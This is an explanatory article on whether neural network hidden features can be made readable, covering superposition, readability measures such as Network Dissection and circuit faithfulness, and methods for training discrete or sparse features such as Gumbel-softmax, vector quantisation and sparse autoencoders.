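# Can the hidden features of neural networks be made readable? Stable training and discrete features

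## What hidden features are and what it means to read them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight (a number that sets how much that connection counts), adds up the results and, in many layers, applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule, the ReLU, changes negative sums to zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The activations of one layer together form its hidden state, which is called "hidden" because it lies between the input and the output, where users of the network never see it.

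Training starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly, example after example, in whatever direction lowers the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of attempts to read networks, points out that people therefore specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. The resulting hidden state has no labels. Smoothly varying numbers suit training, because a small change in a weight then makes a small change in the error, but they suit human readers much less. Much of the research on readable networks is about whether a network can have hidden features that take only a few values, or of which only a few are active at once, and still be as easy to train.

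A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that an image patch shows a dog's snout or that a clause is about music. The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and were not confident in any of them. The first counts every function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because it would include "cat plus car". The second requires that humans understand the property, but a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described yet. They worked with the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give a unit of its own, and admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues use a definition that is easier to test, in which a feature's activity must predict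 when a concept is present and causally affect what the network does with that concept.

### Why a hidden state is hard to read

Some units in image networks each correspond to a single feature, and reading those features only requires checking which units are on. More often, a feature corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, meaning a fixed combination of amounts across many units, such as a small positive amount of unit 12 and a small negative amount of unit 13. The feature's strength is how far the hidden state extends along that direction. Many features contribute to the same units, so a language model's hidden state is dense, meaning that nearly every number in it is non-zero on nearly every input. A value of 0.07 on unit 13 could therefore come from many different features.

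Many units are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues report that single-feature units seem rare in large language models.

Researchers faced this difficulty long before language models grew large. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) described a network for sequences that feeds its hidden activations back into itself at every step, so that its internal representations depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. A year later, Elman followed the hidden states of such a network word by word through a sentence, using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of points varies most. He analyzed the pattern across all the units at once, as does much of the later work on features as directions.

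### Three features in two dimensions

The best-known explanation for why a network would spread its features out like this is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by using directions that overlap.

For example, a layer of only two units might have to represent three features, A, B and C. Two units make a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, so each feature gets an arrow of length 1, with the three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart. A lies along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). The layer stores an input by multiplying each arrow by the strength of its feature and adding the results. Projecting this hidden state onto a feature's arrow reads the feature back. If A is active at strength 1 and the others are off, A reads as 1, but B and C each read as −0.5, a false reading called interference. A ReLU at the output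 turns both negative readings into zero, which recovers this input perfectly.

| Features on, with strength | The two activations | Readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B at 1 | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 1 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | 0.8, 0.35 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
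| A, B and C at 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme fails when features occur together. Two features at full strength are each recovered at half strength, a weak feature next to a strong one disappears, and all three together cancel out. Whether the scheme is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 5% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present on 50% of inputs, the share rises to 57%.

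Elhage and colleagues put the bargain into a formula. For a network without the ReLU, the error behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the arrow for feature $i$ and $I_i$ its importance. The left-hand sum charges for features that the layer fails to store, the right-hand sum for interference. With three equally important features, dropping one and storing the other two at right angles costs 1. The three-spoked arrangement costs 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, and although shorter arrows bring this down to 1, nothing brings it lower, so without the ReLU superposition gains nothing. With the ReLU, and one feature active at a time, the negative overlaps cost nothing at all. The triangle's error falls to zero.

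They then trained small networks to compress made-up features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. In one experiment, the networks had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for many more features than dimensions, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

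How much superposition occurs also depends on the training settings. In the 1,000-feature toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) changed the degree of superposition. Most arrows ended up with a length near 1 or 0, and frequent features tended to get the longer ones.

These are all toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. Superposition would produce polysemantic units in a language model, but finding such units doesn't prove superposition. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for every feature to have its own.

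### Sparse, discrete and named

People who call a feature "readable" may have different properties in mind. A feature is sparse if it is exactly zero on most inputs, discrete if it can take only a few values, and named if someone has matched it to a human concept.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations using only a few active features for each input. Its features are sparse but not discrete, since each can take any positive value when it is on. Each feature also has only an index number, not a name, until somebody studies the inputs that switch it on. A layer whose units could output only +1 or −1 would be discrete but not sparse, since no unit would ever be at zero, and its patterns need not match anything a person would recognise. The gender direction in word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) does have a name, and subtracting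 "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". But the direction isn't sparse, and it isn't discrete either, since words can sit anywhere along it.

"Sparse" is also confusing because it can describe either the features or the hidden state. In the table's second row, only one of the three features is on, but both units are non-zero. A language model can likewise have sparse features and a dense hidden state.

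### How researchers measure readability

One way to score a feature is to compare it with patterns that people have already labelled. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for image networks that had not been designed to be readable. They assembled images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. They treated a unit as "on" wherever its activation was in its top 0.5% across all image positions. For each unit and concept, the score is the area where the unit is on and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of the two holds. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score passed 0.04.

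That is a low bar, since a unit that is on over 100 pixels matches a concept that also covers 100 if they share only 8. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable, so the score is more reliable for comparing networks than for showing that any one unit detects a concept. The cut at 0.5% also turns a continuous activation into an on/off one before the comparison, so the label describes only the unit's strongest responses.

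Human raters checked the labels on a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that recognises places. At the highest convolutional layer (the kind that scans an image patch by patch), they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, against 91% of labels that people had written. At the lowest layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the concept list had few words for what those units detect. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) sorted the same units by the type of concept they detect. At the lowest layer, 57 of 96 units were interpretable, of which 36 responded to colours and 2 to objects. At the highest, 194 of 256 were interpretable, of which 114 responded to objects.

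Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 activations of that highest layer with a random rotation. A following layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network can still classify just as well, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore differ fivefold in how many concepts their units match, so performance alone doesn't determine readability. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the original units matched more concepts because a function like the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with units, whereas the choice of axes is arbitrary where no such function acts.

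Lists of labelled concepts don't cover every feature, particularly for text, so researchers often write the description afterwards. They collect the inputs on which a feature is most active, and a person or another model describes what those inputs share. They then test whether someone who has only the description can predict which new inputs will activate the feature. Barez and colleagues similarly propose judging explanations of a model's behaviour by how much more often people predict its output correctly with the explanation than without it. They complain that current practice rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones, meaning those that are true to the computation the model performs.

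It also matters how many features a reader has to understand. A circuit is the part of a network that does the work for one task, and a smaller circuit leaves less to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and their metric $m$ is the gap between its scores for the two verbs. They ranked units by estimated influence, kept the top few, froze all the others at their average activations and computed

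$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{all frozen})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{all frozen})}$$

Suppose the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything frozen and 3.6 with the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, freezing the circuit and keeping the rest, where faithfulness should fall to 0. A circuit of about 200 units came close to the ideal score on both tests.

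That result counts against the common belief that single units in language models are useless for explanation. But it covers only one grammatical task in four sentence templates, and a short list can consist of units that nobody understands. The number of units also depends on where in the network they are read. Reading them just after the bending rule gave circuits about 100 times smaller than reading the same blocks' output one step later, where no such rule singles out the axes. Arora and colleagues closed part of the remaining gap to sparse autoencoder features only when they switched to a better method for estimating influence.

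A unit can closely match a concept even if later layers don't use it. To learn whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the feature's description predicts. Arora and colleagues did this with questions that require going from a city to its state, and then from the state to its capital. They found small sets of units for individual steps, such as city to state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them.

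Barez and colleagues split such tests into necessity (how much performance is lost when the feature is removed), sufficiency (how much remains when only the feature is kept) and specificity (the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the total effect on all the behaviours tested). If removing a "refusal" feature shifts refusals by 8 points and each of two unrelated behaviours by 1 point, specificity is 0.8. They recommend comparing every result with the same number of random components. By their account, circuits seldom do well on all three measures, and a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. A successful intervention also doesn't show that the feature is the only one involved, since a direction that turns refusal on and off may be one of several ways the model represents it.

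Researchers have taken four positions on whether and how to get features that do well on such measures. The first is to train the network with dense features and translate them afterwards. The second is to build in readable features from the start, so that the network has to compute through them. The third is to use continuous choices during training and discrete ones when the network is in use. Other researchers, including Hewitt and colleagues (2025, cited by Barez and colleagues), suggest that part of what a network computes may have no faithful description in human language.

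## Why discrete features are harder to train

Almost all neural networks learn by gradient descent. The network computes outputs for a batch of training examples, and a loss function condenses the errors into a single number, the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation then works back through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight, which is the change in the loss per unit of change in that weight, for very small changes. Each weight $w$ takes a small step against its gradient:

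$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. With a gradient of 3 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.03. Training repeats this update many thousands of times.

Dense, continuous features suit gradient descent. Every unit contributes to the output, so every unit receives a gradient at every step and keeps learning. The loss also changes smoothly with the weights, so its value after a step is close to what the gradient predicted. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) states that researchers once moved from units with hard thresholds to smooth ones because gradient-based learning is impractical when the loss is mostly flat. Perfect smoothness isn't necessary, though. A ReLU has a kink at zero and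 gets no gradient on inputs where it is off, but networks of ReLUs still train well because most units are on often enough.

### A unit that cannot learn

Suppose a feature is either on or off. A unit multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w$ to get $a = w \times x$, then outputs $h = 1$ (on) if $a$ is above 0 and $h = 0$ (off) otherwise. The network's output $y$ is $h$ times an output weight of 1, and the target is 1. If $x = 1$ and $w = -0.1$, then $a = -0.1$, so the unit is off, $y = 0$, and the squared error is $(0-1)^2 = 1$.

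Raising $w$ to 0.1 would turn the unit on and bring the loss to 0. But the gradient only reflects very small changes, and moving $w$ from −0.1 to −0.0999 leaves the unit off and the loss at 1. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along the path from the loss to the weight:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial w}=(-2)\cdot 1\cdot 0\cdot 1=0$$

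The −2 shows that the output is too low. But it is multiplied by the slope of the threshold, which is 0, so the weight stays at −0.1 no matter how many times the network is trained on the example.

### The straight-through estimator

The simplest remedy is to keep the hard threshold when computing the output, but to replace its slope with 1 when computing the gradient. The gradient in the example becomes −2, and a step with learning rate 0.1 moves $w$ from −0.1 to 0.1. The unit turns on, the loss falls to 0, and so does the gradient. Bengio and colleagues credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and call it the straight-through estimator. (The name is slippery. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that some researchers use it for this crude replacement and others for an estimator derived from a model of random on/off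 units.)

The method needs only one forward and one backward pass, and its gradient estimates have low variance, meaning that they differ little from one random draw to the next. But the estimates are biased, so their average differs from the true gradient.

The straight-through estimator can push the same unit in the wrong direction if the unit switches on at random, with probability $p$, and the target is 0.4. The loss is 0.36 when the unit is on and 0.16 when it is off, so the best $p$ is 0. The true slope of the average loss in $p$ is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.2, which would push $p$ down. The estimator instead uses the slope of the loss at whichever value the unit took, which is 1.2 when it is on and −0.8 when it is off. At $p = 0.1$ these average 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.6, so training pushes $p$ up. It settles at $p = 0.4$, where the average loss is 0.24 instead of 0.16. Bengio and colleagues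 state that the estimate has the right sign for a single layer of units, though not necessarily through several. The single-layer claim holds here for targets of 0 and 1, but evidently not for a target in between.

The straight-through estimator often works despite its bias. In one experiment, a network with 2,000 hidden units, each with a gate open about 10% of the time, classified MNIST images (handwritten digits, a standard small test). Gates trained with the straight-through estimator gave a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.60% for ReLU gates and 1.89% for on/off gates trained with an unbiased estimator. The researchers called this a surprise. The lead over the ReLU gates amounts to 21 of the 10,000 test images.

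ReinMax, a 2023 method, reduces the bias by averaging the slope of the loss at both values of the unit. In the example above, the average of 1.2 and −0.8 is 0.2, which is the correct slope. But ReinMax computes the slope at only one value per pass and gets the correct mix only on average over many draws, so its estimates are noisier than those of the straight-through estimator. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026), which builds on the method, reports a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator.

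Wang and Bui developed two variants of ReinMax that have slightly more bias but less noise. They tested the variants on MNIST with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few random variables and rebuild it. Across six sizes of discrete code, ReinMax had a lower test loss than the straight-through estimator by 10 to 36 points, on losses of roughly 100 to 137. The new variants improved on ReinMax by at most 0.7 points and did slightly worse at one size, so most of the gain on this task came from removing bias. The variant with the least noise did best where each variable had the most options, which suggests that noise matters more as the number of options grows, but results on MNIST are weak evidence about language models.

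### Score-function gradients

There is a way to avoid bias altogether. The unit switches on at random with probability $p$, and training makes whatever it did more likely if the loss came out low and less likely if it came out high. For a unit whose probability is a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of its summed input $a$, the estimate of the gradient in $a$ is

$$\hat g=(h-p)\,L$$

This is a special case of REINFORCE, also called the score-function estimator, and it does not use the slope of the threshold. With a target of 1 and $p = 0.1$, the unit is off nine times out of ten, which gives a loss of 1 and an estimate of (0 − 0.1) × 1 = −0.1. One time in ten it is on, and the loss and the estimate are both 0. The average estimate is −0.09, which is the exact gradient.

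The drawback of this estimate is its high variance. Suppose that errors elsewhere in the network add 10 to the loss whatever this unit outputs. The estimate is then −1.1 nine times out of ten and +9 one time in ten. The average is still −0.09, but the estimates vary about 100 times as much, and most steps are far too large or point the wrong way.

Subtracting a typical loss, or baseline, reduces the variance of the estimates without adding bias. Bengio and colleagues derived the best constant to subtract. In this example it is 10.1, and every estimate then equals −0.09. In real networks, the loss also varies with the random choices of all the other units, and no constant can cancel that variation. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the random choice. Bengio and colleagues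 had to use a learning rate 100 times smaller for their unbiased gates than for the rest of the network to train the gates at all. Computing the exact average instead is infeasible, since 200 on/off units have 2²⁰⁰ possible settings.

An unbiased estimate is worth the noise on some tasks but not on others. *MuProp* (2015) introduced an unbiased estimator with a better baseline, and it clearly beat the straight-through estimator on some tasks. Jang and colleagues later compared the two. With binary units, the two estimators tied at predicting the lower half of a digit from the upper half, but MuProp did better on an autoencoder, with a loss of 109.7 against 116.0 for the straight-through estimator. With ten-way choices, the straight-through estimator was slightly better on the prediction task.

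### Gumbel-softmax and its temperature

Many discrete features are a choice among several options rather than a switch. Suppose option $i$ should have probability $\pi_i$. One way to draw from these probabilities is to add random noise $g_i$ to each $\log \pi_i$ and pick the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the right probabilities. The picking step has no useful slope, so Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a smooth approximation:

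$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The outputs $y_i$ are positive and add up to 1, so the network receives a blend of the options. The temperature $\tau$ sets how close the blend is to a hard pick. For two options, the effect looks like this:

| Temperature | Share of option 1 when its total leads by 0.5 | Slope at that point | Slope when the options tie |
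|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | nearly 0 | 25 |

At high temperatures the gradients are steady, but the network trains on blends that won't occur once it has to make hard picks, which introduces bias. At low temperatures the blends are almost hard picks, so the gradient is close to zero on most draws and very large on the few where two options nearly tie. This makes the variance high. As the temperature approaches zero, the flat threshold comes back.

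Jang and colleagues therefore began at a high temperature and lowered it during training, which is called annealing. For their autoencoders, the temperature fell from 1 to 0.5 over about 7,000 or 69,000 steps, depending on the setting, and then stayed there. With 20 variables of ten options each, the autoencoder's loss was 101.5 with Gumbel-softmax, 110.6 with the score-function estimator and 110.9 with the straight-through estimator, even though all the models had to make hard picks in the test.

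They also tried a hybrid that picks a single option in the forward pass and uses the Gumbel-softmax gradient in the backward pass. It scored 107.8, worse than the soft version, but it can be used where blends make no sense, such as in simulations where a chemical reaction either happens or doesn't. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the hybrid for this and reports that its gradients, though biased, were good enough for optimization in all its applications. In Wang and Bui's tests, the hybrid came within 3 points of ReinMax at all six code sizes.

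The right temperature depends on the model. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) compared bias and variance at several temperatures and found that 0.5 balanced the two well in its own simulation.

### Top-k selection

Some sparse autoencoders choose their active features by top-k selection, which gives sparse features rather than discrete ones. The layer computes all of its activations, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. With activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.79 and $k = 2$, the output is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.

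The method adds no random noise, and the gradients for the features it keeps are correct as long as the selection stays the same. But they don't measure the effect of a different selection. The third feature gets no gradient even if it would have been much more useful than the second. And if a small weight change lifts its activation from 0.79 to 0.81, the output jumps to 0.9, 0 and 0.81, a change that the gradients didn't reflect.

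### Vector quantisation

Vector quantisation makes a whole hidden state discrete at once. The layer has a codebook of, say, 512 vectors, and replaces the hidden state $z$ with the nearest of them, $e$. If $z$ is (0.9, 0.2) and the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the layer outputs (1, 0). A reader then only has to work out what each code stands for. (Language models that compute through codebooks are a later development of this.)

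Choosing the nearest code has zero slope almost everywhere. The autoencoder introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), usually known as VQ-VAE, handles this with the straight-through trick. Its decoder (the half of the network that rebuilds the input) receives

$$z+\mathrm{sg}(e-z)$$

where sg, for "stop-gradient", marks a quantity that backpropagation must treat as a constant. In the forward pass $z$ cancels out and the decoder gets exactly $e$. In the backward pass the bracket counts as a constant, so the gradient passes to $z$ as though nothing had replaced it. But this means that the codes get no gradient from the reconstruction error, so they need a loss of their own:

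$$L=L_{\text{reconstruction}}+\lVert \mathrm{sg}(z)-e\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert z-\mathrm{sg}(e)\rVert^2$$

The middle term pulls the chosen code towards the hidden state. In the example, a step with learning rate 0.1 moves the code from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.04). The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the hidden state towards the code, with a strength set by $\beta$. *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019) reports that without this loss, the hidden states can grow without limit and training diverges. Many implementations use a version, described in *Generative Models* (2026), that drops the middle term and sets each code to a running average of the hidden states that chose it.

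Vector quantization has no sampling noise, so the problem is again bias. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) shows that the error in the copied gradient has an upper limit that depends on the distance between the hidden state and its code. A codebook that covers the hidden states closely should therefore train and reconstruct better, and one with few working codes should do both badly.

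### Divergence and hasty annealing

When training diverges, the loss falls for a while, then climbs and doesn't recover. *Stability Regularization for Discrete Representation Learning* (2022), an anonymous conference submission, shows Gumbel-softmax diverging late in training at a temperature of 0.5. The network had to predict part of an MNIST digit from the rest through a small layer of binary variables.

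The submission attributes the difficulty to bias. It argues that complex networks with small discrete layers can lower their loss by passing information through in-between values, so optimisation moves away from hard choices. The larger gradients that come with low temperatures are an unlikely explanation, because at a temperature of 0.5 the slope at a tie is only 0.5, twice what it is at a temperature of 1. The submission's autoencoder results also suggest that low temperatures are not always harmful. In a simpler network with 100 binary variables, the loss was 107 at a temperature of 0.1 and rose steadily to 132.4 at a temperature of 2.

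The proposed fix was a penalty that favours outputs that stay the same when noise is added to the input. Such outputs tend to be near 0 or 1. The penalty cut the loss at temperature 2 from 132.4 to 122.7 but made no real difference at 0.1, where the outputs were already close to 0 or 1. The divergence appears in one training curve for one architecture, so it shows that training can fail late, but not how often this happens.

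More recent evidence on the speed of annealing comes from *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to work out a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. An inductor writes the program as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 512, and an interpreter carries it out one token at a time. Both make their choices with Gumbel-softmax, and no token's meaning is set in advance. The learned programs were quite readable. Token 231 came to mean "shift the list left by one" and token 476 "shift it by two", and the model wrote a shift by eight, longer than any in training, as four copies of 231 and two of 476.

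In one task, the model had to shift lists by one to five places, in both training and testing. The team varied only how quickly the temperatures fell to 0.5 from their starting values of 8 for the inductor and 2 for the interpreter. Every training run lasted 100,000 steps.

| Steps taken to lower the temperatures | Accuracy, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 or more | 100% |

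The fastest runs failed to learn even the task they trained on, although they had 99,000 steps left at the same final temperature as the successful runs. Later training can't seem to make up for too short a soft phase at the start, perhaps because the model gets stuck with bad choices before it has useful gradients. Unlike in the 2022 divergence, accuracy would stay low from the start. The experiment didn't test temperatures below 0.5, so it doesn't show how much lower they could safely go.

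Macfarlane and colleagues also removed the Gumbel sampling from each part in turn and measured accuracy on programs unlike those in training. In one task, the model trained on shifts of one to five places and was tested on shifts of six to ten. In another, it trained on shifts of seven to nine and was tested on one to three. In the third, it trained on single operations and was tested on combinations of them. Average accuracy was 97% for the full model, 76% without Gumbel sampling in the inductor, and 5% without it in the interpreter. The researchers suspect that removing it from the inductor did less harm because the inductor can learn near-hard choices by itself.

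These figures depend on a search at test time, which uses gradient descent from at least 1,024 starting points to improve the model's first guess at the program. Without the search, even the full model got 0%, 0% and 17% on the three tasks. So the ablation may mostly show that Gumbel sampling produces programs that are easy to search for, which is narrower than showing that it makes discrete features easier to learn. The model also keeps its slightly soft choices when it runs, so the result doesn't include any loss from switching to hard ones.

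### Features that never fire

A feature can also stop learning. In a layer of ReLUs or with top-k selection, an active feature receives a gradient, which may well make it less active, while an inactive feature receives none. Bengio and colleagues described this asymmetry in 2013, noting that working units sometimes by chance enter a state where they are almost always off, and that these "dead" units then take very long to recover. The overall loss can look normal while this happens, so researchers have to count how often each feature fires and look for those that stay at zero over many thousands of inputs.

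One remedy is to track each unit's firing rate and raise its bias, a constant added to its summed input, whenever the rate falls below a target. Noise in the unit's input also helps because it occasionally switches a silent unit on, which allows the unit to receive a gradient.

But a feature can have the right average rate without being discrete. Bengio and colleagues wanted gates that opened fully on 10% of inputs, and used a penalty to hold the average at 0.1. Many gates satisfied the penalty by staying around 0.1 on every input, which made them useless as on/off signals. The researchers had to add noise to push the values apart.

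### Codebook collapse

In vector quantisation, the same problem is called codebook collapse, where the network uses only a small part of its codebook. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (September 2026) still calls it a longstanding challenge that gets worse with large codebooks.

Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, trace the difficulty to the encoder, which produces the hidden states and keeps changing while the codes are being fitted to those states. For example, suppose two codes are at 0 and 1 on a line, and two inputs have hidden states of 0.1 and 0.9, so each input has its own code. An update then shifts both hidden states up by 0.6, to 0.7 and 1.5. Both are now nearest to the code at 1, which moves towards their average of 1.1. Only chosen codes are updated, so the other code stays at 0 for as long as the hidden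 states remain where they are.

They tested two remedies on a set of 30,000 celebrity faces. One also moves the unchosen codes, with those near the hidden state moving the most. The other passes the whole codebook through a small trained network, so any update shifts all the codes together. With codes of 64 numbers each, a common method used 66% of a codebook with 64 entries, 3% of one with 1,024 entries and almost none of one with 8,912. Both remedies used the entire codebook at every size. At the largest size, they also nearly halved the reconstruction score, which measures how far rebuilt images are from real ones, from 26.0 to 14.0 and 13.7.

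Full use of the codebook doesn't guarantee good codes, though. A running-average method also used every code and scored only 19.4. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) points out that usage can also mislead because a codebook can have every code in use while one code handles nearly all the inputs. If one of four codes handles 97% of the inputs and the others 1% each, usage is 100%, but the exponential of the entropy, a standard measure of the effective number of codes, is about 1.2, so anyone monitoring a training run needs both figures.

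Lu and colleagues call the moving encoder the fundamental cause of collapse, which goes further than their evidence. They predicted that larger batches would help because they update more codes at each step, and reconstruction did improve with batch size. But larger batches also make gradients less noisy, which could improve reconstruction for reasons unrelated to dead codes. Shortening the codes from 64 numbers to 3 also raised the common method's usage of the 1,024-entry codebook from 3% to 100%, so the shape of the codebook clearly matters too.

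Lu and colleagues also ask whether the codes and the network need to be trained together at all. Most methods, including theirs, first cluster the hidden states to get an initial codebook, then train both together. Training an ordinary continuous autoencoder, freezing it and clustering its hidden states at the end would take less computation and avoid every problem described here. Lu and colleagues guess that training with the codebook in place stops the autoencoder from merely copying its input, but they know of no study that has checked.

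## Train with all features and translate them afterwards

With language models, it is already standard to train the network first and look for readable features afterwards. Lu and colleagues wanted someone to test this order on image autoencoders.

The best argument for translating features after training is that it doesn't make the model less capable. The most capable language models have dense hidden states, and reading those states doesn't change the weights. Dead features and biased gradients can still spoil the small network that does the translating, but researchers can discard that network and train another. The approach also works on models whose developers never planned for anyone to read them.

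The drawback is that people study a translation while the model still computes with its original features. A demanding test of the translation is to run the model with the translated features in place of the parts they describe. If the outputs stay the same on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the translation contains what the model needs to produce them, but worse outputs mean the model was using something the translation lacks.

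### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a hidden state $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the rule that sets most strengths to zero, and the two $b$ terms are learned constants. Each feature has a direction, stored as a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results.

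For example, suppose the hidden state is (1.3, 1.6) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (0.6, 0.8). Only one feature may be active. If the encoder projects the hidden state onto each direction, it gets 1.3 for P, 1.6 for Q and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.06 for R. R has the largest value, so only R is active, and the decoder outputs 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.24, 1.65). The error has a length of 0.08, about 4% of the length of the hidden state.

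This crude encoder does worse when allowed two features. It would pick R and Q, whose directions overlap, and the decoder would output (1.24, 3.25). Learning the encoder's weights separately from the decoder's lets training correct for such overlaps.

P at 1.3 and Q at 1.6 would rebuild the hidden state perfectly, but that takes two features. The autoencoder uses R instead because its budget favors fewer features. This one hidden state doesn't show whether the network itself computes with R or with P and Q, and much of the argument about sparse autoencoders is about this ambiguity.

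The training loss has up to three parts:

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(f)+\alpha\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

The squared error rewards accurate rebuilding. $S(f)$ penalises activity, and in early sparse autoencoders it was the sum of all the strengths. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) points out that this penalty also weakens features that should be active. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best strength for R in the example falls from 2.06 to 2.01, because the penalty falls by more than the squared error rises. Top-k selection needs no such penalty, because it limits the number of active features directly. The last part of the loss measures how well a group of dead features, usually 512, can rebuild the error that the active features leave, which gives the dead features a gradient again.

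### Selecting features differently in training and in use

Top-k selection gives every input the same number of features, regardless of how much there is to describe. BatchTopK, from Bussmann and colleagues, instead fixes the total number of features for a whole batch of inputs. Suppose the total is four for a batch of two inputs. The first input has features with strengths 5, 4 and 3, and the second has features with strengths 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Top-k with two features per input would keep 5 and 4 from the first and 1.2 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, so the first input gets three features and the second gets one.

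That rule is awkward after training because the features of one input would depend on the other inputs in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold, set to the smallest selected strength in each batch, averaged over many batches. If the smallest selected strength was 1.2 in one batch and 0.8 in another, the threshold is 1.0. A feature with a strength of 1.1 would then be on after training, although the rule would have dropped it from the first batch during training.

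The autoencoder runs under a different rule than it was trained with, but the mismatch is mild because only features near the threshold can change, and the active ones keep their continuous strengths (binary sparse autoencoders give up even those). Bussmann and colleagues don't compare the two rules on the same autoencoder, so it is unclear how much the switch hurts performance, though I would be surprised if it were a lot. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still applies this recipe to every autoencoder it trains and calls the threshold version equivalent, which can be true on average but not for each input.

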